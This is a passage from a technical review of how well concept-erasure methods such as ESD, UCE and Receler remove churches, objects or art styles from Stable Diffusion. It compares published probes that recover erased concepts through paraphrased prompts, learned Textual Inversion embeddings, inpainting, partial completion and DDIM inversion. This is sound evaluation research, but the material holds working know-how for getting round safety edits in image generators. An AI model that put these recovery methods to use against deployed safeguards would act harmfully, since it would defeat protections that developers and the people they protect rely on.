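CA and FMN, the latter run on Stable Diffusion 2.1, barely erase objects even when the prompt names them. The other three methods do well on names but progressively worse on descriptions. With MACE, the model generates the target for only 1.4% of prompts that name it, but for almost 30% of long descriptions. UCE is the worst of the three on names and the best on long descriptions, so the usual test by name would mislead anyone choosing a method to withstand paraphrased prompts.

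These edits also suppress the target substantially when a prompt describes it without naming it, though they fall well short of removing it. On long descriptions, ESD draws the target half as often as the unedited model does, and UCE about a third as often.

EMMA's prefixes made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with SEE's result for red birds. SEE uses up to three separate adjectives, while EMMA uses invented compounds, so the two tests may place different demands on the text encoder.

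Outside the object domain, descriptions rarely produce the concept even in the unedited model, which draws a recognisable celebrity from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. A low rate after erasure is therefore very weak evidence that the concept is gone. Wei and colleagues make this point about celebrities, but it also applies to art styles. After MACE erases a style, the model still reproduces it for 6.9% of long descriptions, which is more than 60% of the unedited model's rate of 10.9%. At rates this low, however, false detections could account for part of both figures.

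Classifiers can also be unreliable at detecting objects. Wei and colleagues labelled a sample of images by hand and measured how much the classifier's labels overlapped with theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the best of the three classifiers they tried, the overlap was 0.97 for the unedited model and averaged 0.68 for three edited ones. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because the unedited model's images all came from prompts that named the object and the edited models' images did not.

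### Prompts selected because they work

Testers can screen out weak descriptions by trying them on the unedited model first. Fuchi and Takagi (2025) do this in *Erasing with Precision*, with a benchmark called EraseEval. They use GPT-4o to write a prompt that suggests the target without naming it, then check whether the unedited model generates the target. If it doesn't, they give GPT-4o its failed attempts and have it try again, up to five attempts in total. Methods that search for inputs using the edited model's gradients test the erasure more thoroughly, but they need access to the model's weights.

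EraseEval has three protocols, which produce four scores between 0 and 1. In the formulas, $f$ is the unedited model and $f_C$ is the model with concept $C$ erased.

The first protocol uses a prompt $p$ that names the target. GPT-4o captions the pictures from both models, and the score is the similarity between the encoded captions:

$$M_1 = \lambda \cos\left(\text{TE}(\text{cap}),\ \text{TE}(\text{cap}_C)\right)$$

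TE is a text encoder. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two automatic checks both find the target in the edited model's picture, and 1 otherwise. When $\lambda$ is 0, the score is 0. The similarity term rewards a sensible substitute. For example, a model that has lost Monet should still produce a picture when asked for a Monet, preferably with the same subject.

The second protocol uses the indirect prompt and compares the pictures themselves through an image encoder, IE:

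$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\left(\text{IE}(f(p)),\ \text{IE}(f_C(p))\right)$$

The third protocol measures general quality on 1,000 COCO captions. It uses the CLIP score, CS, and CMMD, a relative of FID based on CLIP features for which lower is better. The published formulas simplify to

$$M_3 = \min\left(\frac{\text{CS}_{f_C}}{\text{CS}_f},\ 1\right), \qquad M_4 = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(2 - \frac{\text{CMMD}_{f_C}}{\text{CMMD}_f},\ 1\right)\right)$$

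The overall result is the geometric mean of all four, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

Fuchi and Takagi ran 11 methods on 18 concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For art styles, average $M_1$ scores ranged from 0.928 to 0.977, while average $M_2$ scores ranged from 0.178 to 0.578. Van Gogh is the most extreme case. Every method scored above 0.93 when the prompt named him, but on the indirect prompts seven of the 11 scored exactly 0, two more scored below 0.02, and Receler scored 0.226. SDD, a fine-tuning method, had the only high score, 0.576, but it had damaged the model so badly that its $M_4$ was 0. The model may have avoided Van Gogh largely because it could no longer follow prompts.

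These results look far worse than EMMA's for art styles, and the choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. EMMA averages over many descriptions, most of which fail even on the unedited model, while EraseEval keeps a wording that has already worked. EraseEval therefore shows that an effective paraphrase exists and is easy to find, but not how often an ordinary user would happen to write one.

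Some of EraseEval's better results are suspect for the same reason. Tench and the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, scored above 0.5 on $M_2$ with every method, but Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompts for both by hand. If those prompts evoked the target only weakly before erasure, the edits had little to suppress. The sample is also small, with five images per prompt, and intermediate scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.4 could mean that the target came back in half the images, or that it never came back and the pictures changed a lot.

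### When the prompt asks for the target anyway

One reasonable objection to these prompts is that they can penalise a model for following instructions. A prompt for a stone building with a steeple, an altar and rows of pews describes a church without naming it. Even a model that never trained on churches might assemble one from those parts, and the test would count that as failed erasure.

This objection applies most to EMMA because it counts every detection of the target as a failure. Its human check makes the problem worse in one respect, because if people can always tell which object a description means, a model that follows the description can draw little else. One of its Van Gogh prompts lists sunflowers, cypress trees and impasto brushwork, and any painter who followed it would produce something close to a Van Gogh.

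Under EraseEval, the edited model's picture should match the original model's as closely as possible, except for the erased concept. This works well for art styles, since the same scene can be drawn in another style, but less well for objects. If a golf ball fills the frame, removing it leaves little to match, so even a perfect erasure would score lower.

SEE uses the benchmark's category tree to define what belongs to an erased concept. A red bird counts as a bird and a car counts as a vehicle, so there is no argument about whether they merely resemble the concept. But the tree also puts potted plants under furniture, and few people who asked for furniture to be erased would expect plants to be erased too.

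The importance of the objection depends on the standard of success. If the model only has to stop producing churches when the prompt names them, none of these descriptions shows a failure. If it must not draw churches from any likely input, a detailed description that produces one shows a failure, and it hardly matters whether the model retained the concept or assembled the church from the parts described. That distinction does matter for a claim that the knowledge is gone, and prompts that can be satisfied without the erased concept give better evidence about that claim. Fuchi and Takagi give an example in which SPM had erased Van Gogh's style and the prompt asked only for a painting of a starry night. The model still produced one in Van Gogh's style, though any other style would have satisfied the prompt.

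## Learned text embeddings

The U-Net works from an embedding, the numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt. A tester with access to the model can skip the prompt and search directly for an embedding that makes the edited model draw a church, even if no phrase would produce it.

### Why there are more embeddings than words

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a lookup table to replace each token with a list of 768 numbers, its word embedding. It then processes the word embeddings together to produce the final embeddings. The table has 49,408 rows, so a typed prompt can put only 49,408 different points in a given position. The encoder would accept any point in the 768-dimensional space, though almost none of those points belongs to a word.

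An edit that starts from the target's name deals with a few points and whatever lies near them. For UCE, a little algebra shows how much that leaves open. With a single target embedding $c$ and guide $c^*$, the closed-form solution can be written as

$$W = W^{\text{old}} A, \qquad A = I + (c^* - c)\, c^T M^{-1}$$

where $M$ is again the matrix that the solution inverts. The edit has the same effect as passing every embedding through $A$ and then using the original matrix. $A$ depends only on text embeddings, so it is the same in every cross-attention layer. If $A$ has an inverse, the embedding $A^{-1}c$ produces exactly the keys and values that "church" produced before the edit, in all the layers at once.

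$A$ has no inverse only if the edit maps the target and the guide to exactly the same point, making them indistinguishable downstream. In practice, the edit usually maps them to at least slightly different points. But the closer those points are, the further $A^{-1}c$ lies from the embeddings of real prompts, and the text encoder may have no input that produces it. So an embedding that recovers the target usually still exists after UCE, but it takes an experiment to find out whether anyone can reach it.

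### How Textual Inversion searches for an embedding

To use Textual Inversion as a probe, the tester collects pictures of the target and adds one row to the lookup table, for a made-up placeholder word. The tester gives the row starting values, which the search will change.

Each step of the search takes one reference image, converts it to a latent and adds a random amount of noise. The edited model then predicts that noise, with a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the placeholder. The search adjusts the new row to make the prediction more accurate, and after a few thousand steps it has an approximate solution to

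$$e^* = \arg\min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(e), t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $e$ is the new word embedding and $c(e)$ is the encoded prompt that contains it. This is the loss that trained the model in the first place, but the developers minimised it by changing the U-Net's weights $\theta$, of which there are roughly 860 million. Here $\theta$ is frozen and only the 768 numbers in $e$ can change.

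The loss doesn't include the target's name, so the edit's effect on the word "church" doesn't directly affect the search. If the edited weights can still denoise pictures of churches well under some conditioning, the search may find that conditioning. The search adjusts the embedding's 768 numbers by backpropagating the prediction error through the U-Net and the text encoder. This requires access to the model's weights, so the test is white-box.

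The tester then generates images from fresh random noise, using the placeholder in the prompt, and runs the usual detector on them. This stage doesn't use the reference images, so a church in the output must come from the weights or from the learned embedding, which can itself encode some of the concept.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the optimiser may have started in a bad place or stopped too early. Testers can check for this by running the same search on the edited model for a control concept, one that wasn't erased. If the search can't recover golf balls when the model still draws them from an ordinary prompt, its failure to recover churches is little evidence that churches were erased.

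### An ordinary use of the model

Textual Inversion is also a popular way to personalise an image generator. Someone with a few photographs of their dog can learn an embedding for it and then generate images of that dog on a beach. *Multi-Class Textual-Inversion Secretly Yields a Semantic-Agnostic Classifier* describes such methods as adapting image generators to concepts they have not seen. The embedding fits in a file of a few kilobytes, and people share these files.

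Users can bring back an erased concept without meaning to. A couple might learn an embedding of the church where they married and load it into a model from which the developer has erased churches. Someone else might download an embedding for a painting style without knowing that the developer had erased the artist. Learned embeddings are therefore a more realistic test than their mathematics might suggest.

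A developer could stop users from recovering an erased concept with learned embeddings by refusing all new ones, but then nobody could use them for personalisation. If users are to keep personalisation, the edit has to block embeddings for the erased concept and still allow them for other subjects, such as dogs and mugs, which is harder than making the model ignore one word.

### What the search recovers

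Lu and colleagues ran Textual Inversion against all seven erasure methods in their comparison, training each embedding for 3,000 steps on 100 images. The table below gives classification accuracy, with the target's accuracy averaged over the ten object concepts, and repeats the standard-prompt scores for comparison. The figures come from their preprint, and the NeurIPS version reportedly gives the same ones.

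| Method | Target, standard prompt (%) | Target, learned embedding (%) | Controls, standard prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

On standard prompts, all seven methods are within five percentage points of each other, but with learned embeddings they range from 0.6% to 71.2%. ESD-u does better than task vectors on standard prompts, yet the target returns about five times as often with ESD-u when the embedding is learned. The preprint gives standard deviations of at most 3.6 points for the learned-embedding accuracies, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps, but STEREO and task vectors are too close to rank.

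The control column roughly indicates what full recovery would look like. A UCE model draws an unerased concept in 75.0% of images, and it draws the erased one in 71.2% when the prompt contains a learned embedding. By this measure, the model keeps almost all of its ability to draw the erased concept. UCE's CLIP score for the target shows a similar recovery, rising from 22.4 to 30.7, just below the 31.2 for its controls. The accuracy of learned embeddings in the unedited model would be a better comparison, but that entry is blank in the preprint's table.

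The three methods with the highest recovery rates, UCE, ESD-x and RECE, are also the ones that edit only the cross-attention layers. This makes sense because text enters through those layers, and a new embedding can reach the rest of the U-Net by a path that the edit didn't cover. The two versions of ESD make the cleanest comparison because they share a training objective and Lu and colleagues trained both for 200 steps. ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention, which every prompt uses, and its recovery rate is less than half of ESD-x's. That rate is still high for a model that produced the target in only 1.0% of images when the prompt named it.

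RECE's result is more surprising, because its repeated rounds of erasure were supposed to deal with this weakness. But each round removes one embedding through an edit of roughly the same form as UCE's, so by the earlier argument it will usually leave another embedding that produces the concept. Textual Inversion evidently finds one more often than not. Automated searches for prompt wordings had less effect, raising accuracy to 26.8% for UCE and only 7.2% for RECE.

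STEREO held up far better, with 6.3%. Its training includes a search for adversarial inputs, so some of that resistance probably comes from training against a similar test. This makes the result weaker evidence of how the model will respond to a different probe. Task vectors did equally well without such training, which is arguably the more informative result.

Gradient ascent has the best score, but its result is the hardest to interpret. It changes the model's weights to raise the denoising loss on pictures of the target, while Textual Inversion changes an embedding to lower the same loss on the same kind of pictures. If gradient ascent has raised that loss enough, Textual Inversion should fail. It could also fail because the damaged model no longer gives the search a useful direction.

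The CLIP scores for gradient ascent point towards the second possibility. The target scored 24.3 with standard prompts and 22.7 with learned embeddings, so the search's results were slightly less like the target than those from its name. For a one-word target such as "church", the search could have chosen the word's own embedding, so a good search should do at least as well. Denoising error and CLIP similarity are different measures, so the lower score doesn't prove that the search broke down. But Lu and colleagues' tables give learned-embedding results only for erased concepts, and a breakdown is hard to rule out without a control. Control accuracy was down to 52.2%, and the damage behind that drop could have caused a breakdown.

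### A benchmark with two levels of access

Lu and colleagues' search had full access to each edited model. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also measured what happens when the search lacks full access. It uses the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, as targets, and tests ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The benchmark has five scenarios. The first uses text prompts. Two more use learned embeddings, one with access to the edited model's weights and one without. The last two use starting noise recovered from existing images, again with and without access to the weights. All five are scored by concept reproduction rate (CRR). The detector is GroundingDINO, which takes the name of an object and looks for that object anywhere in the picture.

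For the text scenario, Weng and colleagues used five simple prompts, from "A photo of" the target to the bare name, with 30 random seeds each, for a total of 150 images per class. They then used each of the unedited model's images as a reference to learn a separate embedding.

An embedding learned from a single picture can capture much of that picture, including its background and composition, while one learned from 100 pictures is limited to what they share. The search may therefore succeed more easily in the benchmark than in Lu and colleagues' version. The benchmark is closer to how people personalise a model from a handful of photographs, but its reference images were generated by Stable Diffusion, so they are presumably easier for the model to reproduce than a stranger's photographs.

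The black-box test learns the embedding on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then loads it into the edited model. The unedited model serves as a stand-in, or surrogate, because it has the same architecture and anyone can download it. A further version of the test adds slight random noise to the reference image before the search begins. The CRRs, averaged over the ten classes, are:

| Method | Text prompt (%) | White-box embedding (%) | Black-box embedding (%) | Black-box embedding, perturbed image (%) |
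| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 26.5 | 91.1 | 41.2 | 74.0 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 90.4 | 35.7 | 54.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 56.0 | 12.4 | 15.1 |

The unedited model scores 96.1% on the text prompts, so white-box embeddings bring ESD and UCE most of the way back to that rate. UCE recovers to 94% of the unedited model's rate here, close to the 95% of its own control accuracy that it reaches in Lu and colleagues' test. The raw figures differ more, at 90.4% here and 71.2% in Lu and colleagues' test, because it is easier for an image to pass an object detector than to have a classifier rank the target first.

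Weng and colleagues report in the abstract of their paper's March 2026 version that CRR exceeds 90% in the white-box setting. For learned embeddings, CRR is above 90% on ESD and UCE but 56.0% on Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts.

Receler's results also vary widely between classes, which its average doesn't show. When the prompt names the target, dogs appear in 2.0% of images and birds in 2.7%, so the method seems to have erased both about equally well. With white-box embeddings, dogs return in 92.0% of images and trucks in 90.0%, but birds return in only 18.0% and horses in 22.7%. It isn't clear why, and a tester couldn't have predicted this from the text-prompt results. Anyone checking whether a particular concept is gone should test that concept and give little weight to the method's average.

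### What the gap between white-box and black-box means

ESD's CRR is 91.1% when the search has access to the edited model and 41.2% when it doesn't. Both tests use the same edited models and reference pictures, so the 50-point gap comes from whether the search had that access.

The black-box test searches the unedited model for an embedding that produces the target, then checks whether the edit suppresses that embedding as well as the name. With UCE, this depends on the overlap $s(d)$ between the learned embedding $d$ and the target's own, as it does for ordinary wordings. A white-box search uses the shifted keys and values from the start, so it can find an embedding that still produces the target.

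A high white-box rate with a much lower black-box rate therefore suggests that the edit has blocked the old routes to the concept but left much of the model's ability to draw it. ESD, UCE and Receler all fit this pattern. Receler's black-box result is the most misleading of the three. At 12.4%, it is lower than the rate for ordinary text prompts, so a tester who had only that figure might conclude that learned embeddings posed no problem.

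The black-box rate is also quite sensitive to small changes in the test. Adding a little noise to the reference images raises it from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD, though the model's weights and the tester's knowledge of them are unchanged. Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the noise shifting the learned embedding's meaning, which makes the embedding harder for the edit to suppress. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that, with ordinary prompts, the target returned more often when the prompt's embedding was further from the target's.

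The effect of the noise varies, however. For UCE, it raises the rate for cats from 62.0% to 93.3%, close to the white-box figure of 96.0%, but lowers the rate for ships from 70.0% to 59.3%. For Receler, it makes hardly any difference. A low black-box rate may only mean that the tester transferred the wrong embeddings, so it is safer to treat the rate as a minimum.

Weng and colleagues' class-by-class table of embedding results has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how well the transferred embeddings work on the model where the search found them. UCE's black-box rate for airplanes is 7.3%, well below the 36.0% for text prompts. The edit might suppress those embeddings especially well, or they might never have produced many airplanes. Running the same embeddings through the unedited model would show which explanation is right.

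Which of the two rates matters more depends on how people get the model. Weng and colleagues say that white-box access is rarely realistic, which is reasonable for a commercial service that keeps its weights private. But anyone who downloads an edited model has that access, and much of the appeal of concept erasure comes from the hope that it would still work in a downloaded model. When a service keeps its weights private, the black-box attack is still possible if the service accepts users' embedding files and the unedited model or a close relative is public. Neither attack is possible if the service accepts only typed text.

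## Partial images and inverted latents

Prompts and learned embeddings both reach the U-Net through cross-attention. A tester can bypass this route by giving the edited model visual information, such as part of a picture of a church or starting noise computed from such a picture. These tests resemble ordinary use, because people who repair or rework photographs with a generator supply the same kind of input.

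### Filling in a masked centre

For the inpainting probe, the tester masks the centre of a picture of a church and gives the edited model the rest. At each denoising step, the sampler typically resets the visible part to a copy of the original with the noise level for that step, so the model can use the surroundings but generates only the gap. A model that has lost the concept of a church should fill the gap with something else, or fill it badly.

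Lu and colleagues ran this probe on all seven of their erasure methods and measured the CLIP similarity between the filled area and the target's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, and the edited models ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE. Task vectors scored 25.9, even though learned embeddings had recovered the target in only 6.2% of that method's images. When the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the task-vector model painted a recognisable version of the missing area.

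The scores are close together, though, and don't always match the pictures. Lu and colleagues say that STEREO and gradient ascent produce little or no meaningful inpainting, but ESD-u scores lower (23.9) than gradient ascent (24.8).

Their other measure, classification accuracy, is even less informative, because they ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the part that the tester supplied. The edited models all score between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. The model edited with gradient ascent scores 61.7%, yet it draws the target in only 0.6% of images when a prompt names it. The visible walls and steeple probably account for much of that gap. Classifying the same pictures with the centre left grey would show how much.

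### Finishing an image that the original model began

The completion probe supplies an unfinished image. The original model starts to generate a church and stops after 5 or 10 of its 50 denoising steps. The edited model receives the half-formed latent and carries out the remaining steps, and a classifier checks whether the finished picture shows a church. The table sets Lu and colleagues' results beside those from two text probes, an automated search for prompt wordings and Textual Inversion:

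| Method | Prompt search (%) | Learned embedding (%) | Completion after 5 steps (%) | Completion after 10 steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| UCE | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| RECE | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task vectors | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
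| Gradient ascent | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

RECE looks strong against the prompt search, but it still completes the target in 45.4% of images when the original model runs the first ten steps. Lu and colleagues call this surprising, but it is less surprising given RECE's result with learned embeddings.

For STEREO, neither text probe recovers the target more than 6.3% of the time, and the rate for completion after five steps is only 3.2%. After ten steps, the rate rises to 21.2%, which a tester who tried only text or stopped at five steps would have missed.

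Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors rarely complete the target from the same kind of starting point. Ten steps by the original model therefore don't determine the final image, so the high rates for UCE and ESD-x must come partly from those models' own weights. The low rates are harder to interpret because, as with learned embeddings, the published table gives no scores for control concepts.

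The two visual probes also disagree about task vectors, which do badly at inpainting and well at completion.

Lu and colleagues adapted completion from *Unlearning or Concealment?*, a 2024 paper by Sen Sharma and colleagues. According to *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026), the 2024 protocol starts from a finished reference image. The tester encodes the image as a latent, adds noise up to a chosen fraction $\psi$ of the noise schedule, and has the edited model remove the noise without any text. The 2026 paper sets $\psi$ to 0.6, so the edited model carries out only the last 60% of the denoising. In Lu and colleagues' version, the edited model carries out 80% or 90%, which makes it less likely to fail the test.

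The audit produces two scores. The Concept Confidence Score is a classifier's confidence that the output still belongs to the target's category, and it should be low after a successful erasure. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* defines the Concept Retrieval Score as the CLIP similarity between the output and the reference image, but says it should be *high* for a model that has lost the concept. By that definition, a model that reproduced the reference church perfectly would get the best possible score. Anyone who reuses this score should first run it on the unedited model to check whether high or low values indicate success.

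### Running the sampler backwards

DDIM inversion starts from a finished picture and works back to noise. DDIM is a sampler that adds no randomness of its own, so the starting noise, the prompt and the weights together determine the picture. At each step, it estimates the clean latent $\hat z_0$ and then moves to a slightly less noisy version of it:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$$

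Here $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from the noise schedule and falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. It has nothing to do with the guidance scale $\alpha$. Solving for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and $b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$. The trouble is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. Ordinary DDIM inversion gets round this by using the prediction for the previous latent, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1}, c, t-1)$, in place of the one it needs. The error at each step is small, but the errors build up over 50 steps.

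To use inversion as a probe, the tester encodes a picture of a church, runs the inversion steps up to pure noise, and has the edited model generate normally from that noise. If a church comes out, the edited model can still produce one from some starting noise.

Weng and colleagues included this test in M-ErasureBench, with the unedited model's own pictures as references. In the white-box version, the edited model does both the inversion and the regeneration. In the black-box version, the unedited model does the inversion. They tried four prompts: an empty one, the word "image", the word "object" and the target's name. The concept reproduction rates, averaged over ten classes, are:

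| Method and access | Empty prompt (%) | "image" (%) | "object" (%) | Target's name (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD, white-box | 92.9 | 70.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| ESD, black-box | 57.3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 39.5 |
| UCE, white-box | 94.9 | 74.7 | 47.9 | 91.2 |
| UCE, black-box | 95.2 | 58.9 | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| Receler, white-box | 94.4 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| Receler, black-box | 79.0 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 28.0 |

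With white-box access and an empty prompt, all three methods exceed 92%, close to the unedited model's 96.1% on ordinary text prompts. Receler's result stands out because learned embeddings recovered the target only 56.0% of the time.

### Why naming the target can reduce recovery

Classifier-free guidance explains why asking for an airplane makes an airplane less likely. With an empty prompt, guidance has nothing to amplify, so regeneration can retrace the path that inversion found. Any other prompt adds a push, which Weng and colleagues amplified with a guidance scale of 7.5. In an ESD model, prompting with the target's name pushes the image away from the target.

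However, much of the drop is unrelated to the erased name. For all three methods, the word "object" lowers the white-box rate at least as much as the name does, presumably because any strong push takes sampling off the recovered path.

UCE is the exception, as naming the target barely lowers its white-box rate, from 94.9% to 91.2%. This is possibly because UCE has made the name nearly meaningless. If the edited model makes almost the same prediction for "airplane" as for an empty prompt, guidance has little difference to amplify. In the black-box version, the word still has its old meaning in the unedited model, so inverting with the name would give noise that suits that meaning. The edited model would then process the name differently, which would fit the fall to 34.7%.

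With an empty prompt, the UCE result is about 95% with either kind of access. This follows almost directly from UCE's closed-form edit, which barely affects prompts that have little overlap with the target's name. ESD's black-box rate is far lower, at 57.3%, which suggests that its edit did change what the model does without a prompt.

Weng and colleagues also tried inverting with a different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and regenerating with the edited 1.4 models. With an empty prompt, the mismatch unexpectedly raised ESD's black-box rate to 89.9% and Receler's to 90.5%, but lowered UCE's to 78.1%. The UCE figure contradicts the paper's claim that the rates are consistently higher than with a matching model. They attribute the increases to the mismatched noise falling outside the region where the edit learned to suppress the target. These results suggest trying more than one surrogate when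 testing without access to the edited weights.

### A repair that works during sampling

Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE, for Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure. It leaves the weights alone and intervenes once, roughly a fifth of the way through sampling. At that point it reads the cross-attention maps for the target's name, which show the parts of the latent that respond to the word, and combines them into a mask $M$. It then replaces the masked area with fresh random noise $\xi$:

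$$z_t \leftarrow (1 - M)\odot z_t + M \odot \xi$$

The edited model continues from there and, with the target's outline gone, has to fill the gap with new content, while the rest of the picture stays mostly as it was. In the published examples, some airplanes and ships disappear, and some dogs and cats are replaced by other content. Intervening too early disturbs the whole layout, while intervening too late leaves visible seams or traces of the target.

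In the white-box test with an empty prompt, IRECE lowers the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler, and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "up to 40%", although 40 points is about the smallest of the three reductions. Even with IRECE, the target comes back more often than it does from ordinary text prompts without IRECE. Results also differ a lot by class. For UCE, the rate falls from 95.3% to 26.7% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 82.0% for automobiles.

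These are substantial reductions, but IRECE hides the concept without removing it. To find a church in the latent, it needs a network that still links the word to the right region. The paper's main text uses the unedited model for this, while its supplement uses the edited one in the white-box case. IRECE is also part of the sampling program, so anyone running the downloaded weights can leave it out. That makes the white-box figures a little artificial, and the black-box ones more relevant to a company that controls its own sampler. In the black-box case with an empty prompt, the rates fall to 29.0% for ESD, 37.9% for Receler and 54.7% for UCE.

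### How likely the recovered noise is

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* tests whether the recovered latents are about as likely as ordinary starting noise. The study covers nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes, tench, garbage trucks and Van Gogh's style. It inverts each image using the image's caption and ReNoise, a method that refines each backward step several times to reduce approximation error.

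A starting latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains $k = 4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, and the sampler draws each from a standard normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood of a latent $z$ is therefore

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$$

For randomly drawn noise, the negative log-likelihood is nearly always close to 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower value is not always better. A latent of all zeros has the lowest value possible, but the model draws poor pictures from it because training never included anything like it.

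Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore use a relative score. They invert a set $E$ of pictures of the erased concept and a reference set $R$ of COCO photographs, and ask how far each set's likelihoods lie from those of real random noise $\mathcal{N}$:

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(\text{NLL}(E),\ \text{NLL}(\mathcal{N}))}{\text{EMD}(\text{NLL}(R),\ \text{NLL}(\mathcal{N}))}$$

EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. A score near 1 means the noise behind images of churches is about as ordinary as the noise behind everyday photographs. A successful erasure should raise the score well above 1, and the paper gives an invented example that scores 43.

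No edited model came anywhere near that. The paper's text puts the highest score at 2.49, for ESD on parachutes. Its appendix gives 2.43 for the same case, and also gives scores for the unedited model:

| Concept | Relative distance, unedited model | Relative distance, edited models | Target detected, unedited model (%) | Target detected, edited models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 | 96 | 96 |
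| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 | 96 | 94–98 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 | 82 | 80–86 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 | 78 | 76–78 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 | 88 | 88 |

Parachutes score above 2 even in the unedited model, so most of ESD's score reflects the difference between pictures of parachutes and COCO photographs. The paper also suggests that a score below 1 means a model has lost the word but kept the concept, yet the unedited model, which has had nothing erased, scores 0.52 on tench. The stronger finding is that editing hardly changed the scores. By this measure, the noise that produces a church image is about as ordinary after erasure as before.

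The measure is fairly crude because the likelihood depends only on the latent's length, $\lVert z \rVert$. A latent could have exactly the right length and still contain a faint outline of a church that random sampling would never produce. The measure does catch some unnatural inputs, though. When the researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result, the recovered latent had an NLL of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for random noise. The intact picture's latent had an NLL of 23,050, about two standard deviations below that average. The model also reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately than the intact one.

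Rusanovsky and colleagues then looked for several starting points for the same picture. They took ten unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until it decoded to the target picture, and inverted the results. This gave ten well-separated latents for each picture, and the edited models drew a recognisable church from 86% to 94% of them. An edit that blocked one starting point would therefore still leave the others. This was also the only test in which erasure seemed to make the noise less ordinary. ESD's relative distance was 4.47 for churches, compared with 2.94 in the unedited model, and 6.57 for Van Gogh, compared with 4.89. However, the test used only five target pictures per concept.

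### Inversion without text

The captions in that study probably named the target in many cases, so the text route still played a part. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, remove it by inverting and regenerating with an empty prompt. Without a caption to steer the predictions, the approximation error of ordinary DDIM inversion does more damage. TINA+ goes back to the exact relation between neighbouring latents and adjusts $z_t$ until the two sides agree, by minimising

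$$\lVert a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - z_t \rVert^2$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt.

This makes the inversion more accurate, but it can also make the results more misleading. The researchers ran the same procedure on an untrained U-Net with random weights. Ordinary DDIM inversion "recovered" Van Gogh's style from it for 48% of the target pictures, and the more accurate version did so for 60%. Recovery is usually taken as evidence that a network has learned the style, so these results are false positives.

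The inversion formula suggests how this can happen. If a network predicted no noise, each inversion step would only multiply the latent by $a_t$, and the final "noise" would be $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$, a very faint copy of the picture. Sampling would then scale that copy back up. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that on the random network, the latent's squared length collapsed when it should have grown.

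TINA+ uses that collapse as a warning sign. If one adds the proper amount of noise to a clean latent $z_0$ with $D$ numbers in it, the expected squared length at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)D$$

TINA+ penalizes the search whenever the actual value falls more than ten standard deviations below this. It also skips the first tenth of the backward steps, where the calculation is fragile, and adds the right amount of random noise instead. On the random network, skipping those steps lowered the false recovery rate to 28%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0%.

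With those safeguards in place, the probe still recovered erased concepts from most edited models. These are the five methods that Xiang and colleagues tested on both style and objects, including AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts:

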